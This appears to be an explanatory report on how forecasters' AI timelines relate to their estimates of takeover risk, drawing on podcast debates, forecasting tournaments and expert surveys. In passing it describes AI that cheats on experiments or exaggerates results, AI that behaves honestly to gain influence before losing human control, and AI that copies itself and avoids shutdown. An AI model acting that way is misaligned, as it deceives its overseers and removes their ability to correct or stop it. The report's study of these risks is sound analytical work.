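Cotra's rough estimate for November 2026 was tenfold. A company that could run hundreds of thousands of fast AI researchers might well reach 1,600, but 2.6 million would be much harder. All three figures would rise as the easier ideas ran out. Nobody has measured labour's share well enough to choose between the rows, so people who accept everything in METR's report can still disagree about the intelligence explosion.

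Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI had fully automated AI research, though he was unsure. He expected current weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away" relatively quickly after that. His forecast therefore depends less on what today's models can do outside AI research. It is also hard to check in advance, because a weakness that persists until research is automated doesn't count against it.

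The two also discussed whether a computer can verify AI research. A proof checker can confirm a theorem at once, which makes it easy to train AI on mathematics. A computer can also score a new training method, but this may take an expensive experiment, and a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. The autumn's mathematical results are therefore good evidence that AI improves very quickly where checking is easy, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

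### Will AI stay nice?

Patel said the other important crux was how AI would treat people once it far exceeded them in numbers and cognitive power, and how much it matters that current AI is mostly pretty nice. Kokotajlo corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years, saying instead that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially.

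Participants discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Like descendants, AI inherits something from people, because it learns from human writing and from earlier models that people have trained. If this inheritance lasts, the good behaviour of current AI is evidence about how later systems will behave. But if superintelligence is more like an invader, with no obligation to people, earlier good behaviour might only reflect what AI could not yet do.

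After an intelligence explosion, people might be unable to retrain or switch off an AI that treated them badly. As with the threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, nobody can safely create this situation for a test, so an AI's good behaviour under supervision is only limited evidence of how it would behave then.

Misalignment could also affect the dates, a possibility Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed. A company that relied on an AI that cheats on experiments or exaggerates its results might waste months, delaying the intelligence explosion. An AI that did honest research in order to gain influence later would cause no such delay, so the slowdown would give the least protection against the most dangerous systems.

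How much of their disagreement is about dates? Suppose, purely for illustration, that Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion would lead to takeover 70% of the time and Erdil thinks 20%. Combining these with a 55% chance of an explosion before 2029 for Kokotajlo, and 20% for Erdil, gives:

| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Takeover in 20% of cases | Takeover in 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|
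| 20% | 4% | 14% |
| 55% | 11% | 38.5% |

The risk would be 4% on Erdil's views and 38.5% on Kokotajlo's. Replacing Erdil's dates with Kokotajlo's raises the 4% to 11%, and replacing his view of alignment instead raises it to 14%. For the period before 2029, the two beliefs contribute about equally to the difference.

Dates matter less over a longer period. If both men thought AI of this kind was 90% likely to arrive by 2060, they would put the long-run risk at 18% and 63%, and the whole difference would come from their views on alignment. That calculation assumes a later arrival is no safer. If the extra years made alignment more likely to succeed, part of the difference would depend on dates.

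### Mowshowitz and Patel

Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He asked, "Did you need three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own pace? On this view, some of November's revisions were large partly because forecasters had fallen behind the existing evidence, and partly because the new evidence was strong.

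He also gave a reason to distrust precise dates, which is that the past measurements are noisy and, when growth is accelerating, a small change in the acceleration can greatly change a milestone's predicted date. Consistent with this, the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the same milestones moved by years within months in 2026.

Mowshowitz took a bleak view of the available plans, but on 26 November he wrote in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he was thankful "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". These views are consistent, because he thinks humanity will probably not lose control in 2027 and that governments or companies may still act to slow AI down. Someone can believe that a plan is urgently needed and that no adequate one exists, and still think the worst outcome is fairly unlikely in the coming year.

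Patel, who interviewed Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil in November, had recently changed his own forecast. In June 2025, he had argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) that models' inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck. Early in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected it to arrive by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

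In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still treats the bottleneck as real and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. But he now thinks AI can soon automate AI research, which could then compress so much progress into a year that the other limitations disappear. This belief about one kind of work moved his forecast by years, so evidence that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics should move it back.

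### When a disagreement changes the advice

Kokotajlo, Christiano and Mowshowitz give different probabilities for different milestones, yet all three want more time before anyone builds superintelligence. A simple calculation shows why their dates make so little difference. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrived, and that its costs, including delayed benefits and political effort, are as bad as two percentage points of takeover risk:

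| Chance that superintelligence arrives soon | Takeover risk if it arrives, without and with a pause | Risk the pause removes | Worth pausing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% and 40% | 10 points | Yes |
| 33% | 60% and 40% | 6.7 points | Yes |
| 20% | 60% and 40% | 4 points | Yes |
| 5% | 60% and 40% | 1 point | No |
| 50% | 4% and 3% | 0.5 points | No |

The first three rows use probabilities close to those of Kokotajlo, Christiano and Erdil, and all three lead to the same advice. A change in the timeline forecast would reverse that advice only if it lowered the chance of an early arrival below 10%.

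In the last row, the person agrees with Kokotajlo about dates but thinks alignment is nearly solved. The pause's downsides now outweigh its benefits, and would even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, because the pause would then remove only one point of risk. Such a person might reasonably want to go faster, to get the benefits of AI sooner. Sam Altman's dates in 2025 were much like Kokotajlo's, and he kept trying to build AGI.

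Extreme pessimism about alignment can also reverse the advice. Someone who thinks a one-year pause would lower the risk only from 99% to 98% should reject it as useless and ask for an indefinite halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Erdil's actual position shows that the downside of a pause matters as well. He thinks it is too early for one, probably for the reason given in the episode's subtitle: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that most people thought pointless might collapse, which could make it harder to get a second one when the danger was clearer. If that raises the downside from two points to five, pausing is worthwhile only for someone who gives superintelligence at least a 25% chance of arriving soon. Christiano's estimate of one in three meets that threshold, but Erdil's 20% does not.

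Christiano would answer that waiting is also risky, because people may understand the danger only once the intelligence explosion has begun, when poor security would make it hardest to stop. Erdil's advice works if clear warnings come while a pause is still possible, and he has more reason to expect that because he thinks a sudden explosion is less likely than Christiano does. Whichever of them is right, they could agree to start improving security immediately, so that a later pause is easier to sustain, and relations with China, so that it is easier to negotiate.

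## What surveys and forecasting panels show about the two beliefs

Four people's views cannot show whether those who expect AI sooner generally also expect it to go worse. Surveys and forecasting panels could, but their organisers usually ask about dates and dangers in separate questions and publish the answers separately. The 2022 survey behind the race model is unusual because the same people said when they expected catastrophe and when they expected alignment.

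Results reported separately for each question cannot show whether the same people hold both beliefs. Suppose half of the people in a survey expect human-level AI by 2047, and 40% think there is at least a 10% chance that it leads to extinction. That 40% could fall entirely within the half who expect human-level AI by 2047, or entirely outside it.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most detailed study of the disagreement comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity that included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, mostly political ones, a year or two ahead. The median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. In April and May 2023 the institute brought 22 people together to find out why such estimates differ. *Roots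 of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened.

The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and others who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the study can help explain a large disagreement but cannot show how common either view is.

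For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

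Even that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. By the end, each side could also state the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

### Dates or danger?

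The two groups agreed that powerful AI was very likely this century. The median probability that AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The groups could still disagree about timing, since someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both give 90%.

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics expected that AI would be adopted slowly and that many important tasks would still need people. They also thought AI would have trouble gaining power over the physical world until robots were much better.

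Over a thousand years, however, the sceptics were almost as worried. The participants gave probabilities that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. For this broad set of harms, much of the disagreement is about when they would happen.

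Extinction this century is different. A question about economic growth makes it possible to separate the two beliefs roughly. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would probably require transformative AI. The sceptics gave it 2%. If that growth happened, the concerned group would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 26%, and otherwise at about 20%. The sceptics would put it at 0.5% and 0.1%. Combining each group's view of the danger with each forecast of growth gives:

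| Chance of explosive growth by 2070 | Sceptics' view of the danger | Concerned group's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.11% | 19.9% |
| 43% | 0.27% | 22.4% |

If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's growth forecast, their estimate would more than double but stay below a third of one per cent. Nearly all of the gap in percentage points comes from the groups' different views of what would happen in a given future, not from how soon they expect rapid growth. The calculation combines medians from different people and uses growth as a proxy for AI's arrival, but neither problem seems large enough to reverse the result.

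The participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a bad sign. If it happened, ten would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it, and four would not change it. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close, others that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Among the concerned participants, six would become less worried and five more worried.

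Optimism about alignment is only part of why the sceptics thought the danger was low. Many also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard even for a hostile AI, and that people would respond to early signs of harm. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median estimate of the risk to 2%, but the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

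### The search for a deciding question

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 developments that might change people's minds by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The participants estimated how likely each development was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The organisers calculated what the participants would think of the risk if it didn't.

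| Development by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown in the real world | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
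| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question in the first row would narrow the gap between the groups the most. For a typical pair, the answer would reduce it from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants lowering their risk estimates if evaluators had not found these abilities by 2030. The sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold if evaluators did find them, but they thought this very unlikely.

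The result in the second row would probably increase the disagreement between the groups. The concerned group trusted alignment researchers' judgement, so they would take it as very good news if those researchers changed their minds, and as bad news if they didn't. Most sceptics would ignore it and pay more attention to superforecasters changing their minds.

The mathematics row is the most out of date. The sceptics thought the development it describes was more likely than the concerned group did, and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of new mathematical results. Judging by both groups' answers in 2023, these results should hardly change their views of the danger, though such results have led other people to expect superintelligence years earlier than they had before.

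People may not react as they predict. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median risk estimate rose to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, the estimate fell to 17%, perhaps because more of them thought such disasters would provoke a serious response.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns of belief among AI experts who had not been chosen for opposing views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academic researchers, rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

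Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The tool cluster also favoured "shorter timelines". Field had asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it, so this result means people who think AI is controllable want AGI sooner. It does not show whether people who expect AGI early are more worried.

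Two of the statements come closer to a forecast. Safety researchers agreed more than academics that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI (average ratings of 3.57 and 2.40). They disagreed much more that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about (1.86 and 3.18) and that people overstate catastrophic risks (1.57 and 3.27). This suggests that the most worried group also expected AGI soonest. But only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them through one fellowship, and the statement that AGI was too far away to worry about combines a view on timing with an opinion about whether to worry.

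Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about ideas from AI safety, though people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and survival. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field suggested that explaining such concepts would help people discuss the risk. It might, but the sceptics in the institute's project spent weeks on these arguments and barely changed their views.

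### The larger surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those it contacted. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The corresponding date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116.

Depending on how the risk question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many of the same people were hopeful, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such AI were more likely than bad ones. The main results report dates and risks separately, so they don't show whether the people who expected AI by 2030 were the ones who feared extinction.

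*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and that answers new questions every month. Its experts include 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from the industry. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every round. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first round and the eighth, nine months later.

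The institute asked experts what percentage of its panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched events. The average answer was 23%, and the institute announced this early result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario could think there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected.

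In April and May 2026, the panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the expert's median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

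The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057. That is decades later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts for a broadly similar milestone.

In the next round, which the institute described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If such a catastrophe requires AGI, the panel's answers imply a risk of about 5% in the cases where AGI arrives by 2050. In the 2022 forecasting thread, Quintin Pope put the risk at 4% if AGI arrives between 2040 and 2060, and Lifland put it at 50%. The comparison is rough, because the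 definitions of catastrophe differ and an AGI built in 2049 would have little time to cause one by 2050. But it suggests that the panel's figure is low partly because the panel thinks AGI is not very dangerous, as well as because it expects AGI to arrive late.

The institute has published no joint analysis of the panel's dates and risks. It could produce one, since the same people answer both kinds of question. For now, readers can only compare groups:

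| Group | Median year for AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Share who expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Here, the groups that expect faster progress are more hopeful, whereas in the 2023 project the group that expected AI to take over sooner was far more worried. Three group averages are weak evidence about individuals, and someone could expect AI to be good for the US while still fearing a small chance of disaster. Even so, the two results don't support a general rule that short timelines go with pessimism.

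### Who has been right about progress

Forecasters can at least check their past predictions about capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted within six months took between six and 18 months.

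Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was also too cautious, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

Superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

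The institute's panel also made a forecast that soon looked too low. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

People with short timelines have been more accurate on some questions than on others. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from people who mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reported that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. It overestimated how much the public would care about AI, which was also the largest error in *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2026. This error matters for forecasts of risk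 because many of them depend on whether people notice the danger and respond.

Todd's comparison covers one period in which progress was faster than most people expected. A single surprise like this makes almost every cautious forecast wrong, so a hundred questions about that period provide much less evidence about forecasting skill than a hundred unrelated ones. Company leaders also have inside information and some control over what their companies release.

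Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### Why the record does not extend to alignment

The superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI progress is some evidence against their low risk estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics assumed at the outset that the world usually changes slowly, and the past few years have given reason to doubt that. But the growth calculation suggests that correcting this assumption would raise the sceptics' estimate only from about 0.1% to 0.3%. The risk also depends on how AI would behave and how people would respond, which the capability questions did not test.

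A forecaster's good record on the speed of AI progress also doesn't help us judge their view of the danger. Company leaders predicted the speed most accurately, yet Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 25%, while Altman has looked forward to a "glorious future".

Benchmarks produce results every few months, so forecasters can find out that they were wrong and adjust. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, a catastrophe would probably leave nobody to compare forecasts, and years without one reveal very little. Suppose someone in April 2023 gave equal weight to the two groups' starting estimates of the risk by 2100, 25% and 0.1%, and spread each risk evenly over the period. If no catastrophe had occurred by December 2026, that person should still give the concerned group a weight of about 49.7%. The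 weight should change even less if the concerned group expects most of the danger in the 2030s.

Combining the two beliefs also requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance that alignment will be ready if superintelligence arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2032 instead, nobody can score the forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, noted that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds, including conditional ones. Replacing human panels with AI forecasters therefore doesn't remove the problem.

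Forecasters could build a track record on narrower alignment questions, such as how often next year's agents will cheat or whether a lie detector that works on one model will work on its successor. That record would show who understands the alignment of current systems, but it would be only limited evidence of who can judge systems whose work people cannot follow. Leike and Hubinger expect the hardest problems to begin with those systems.
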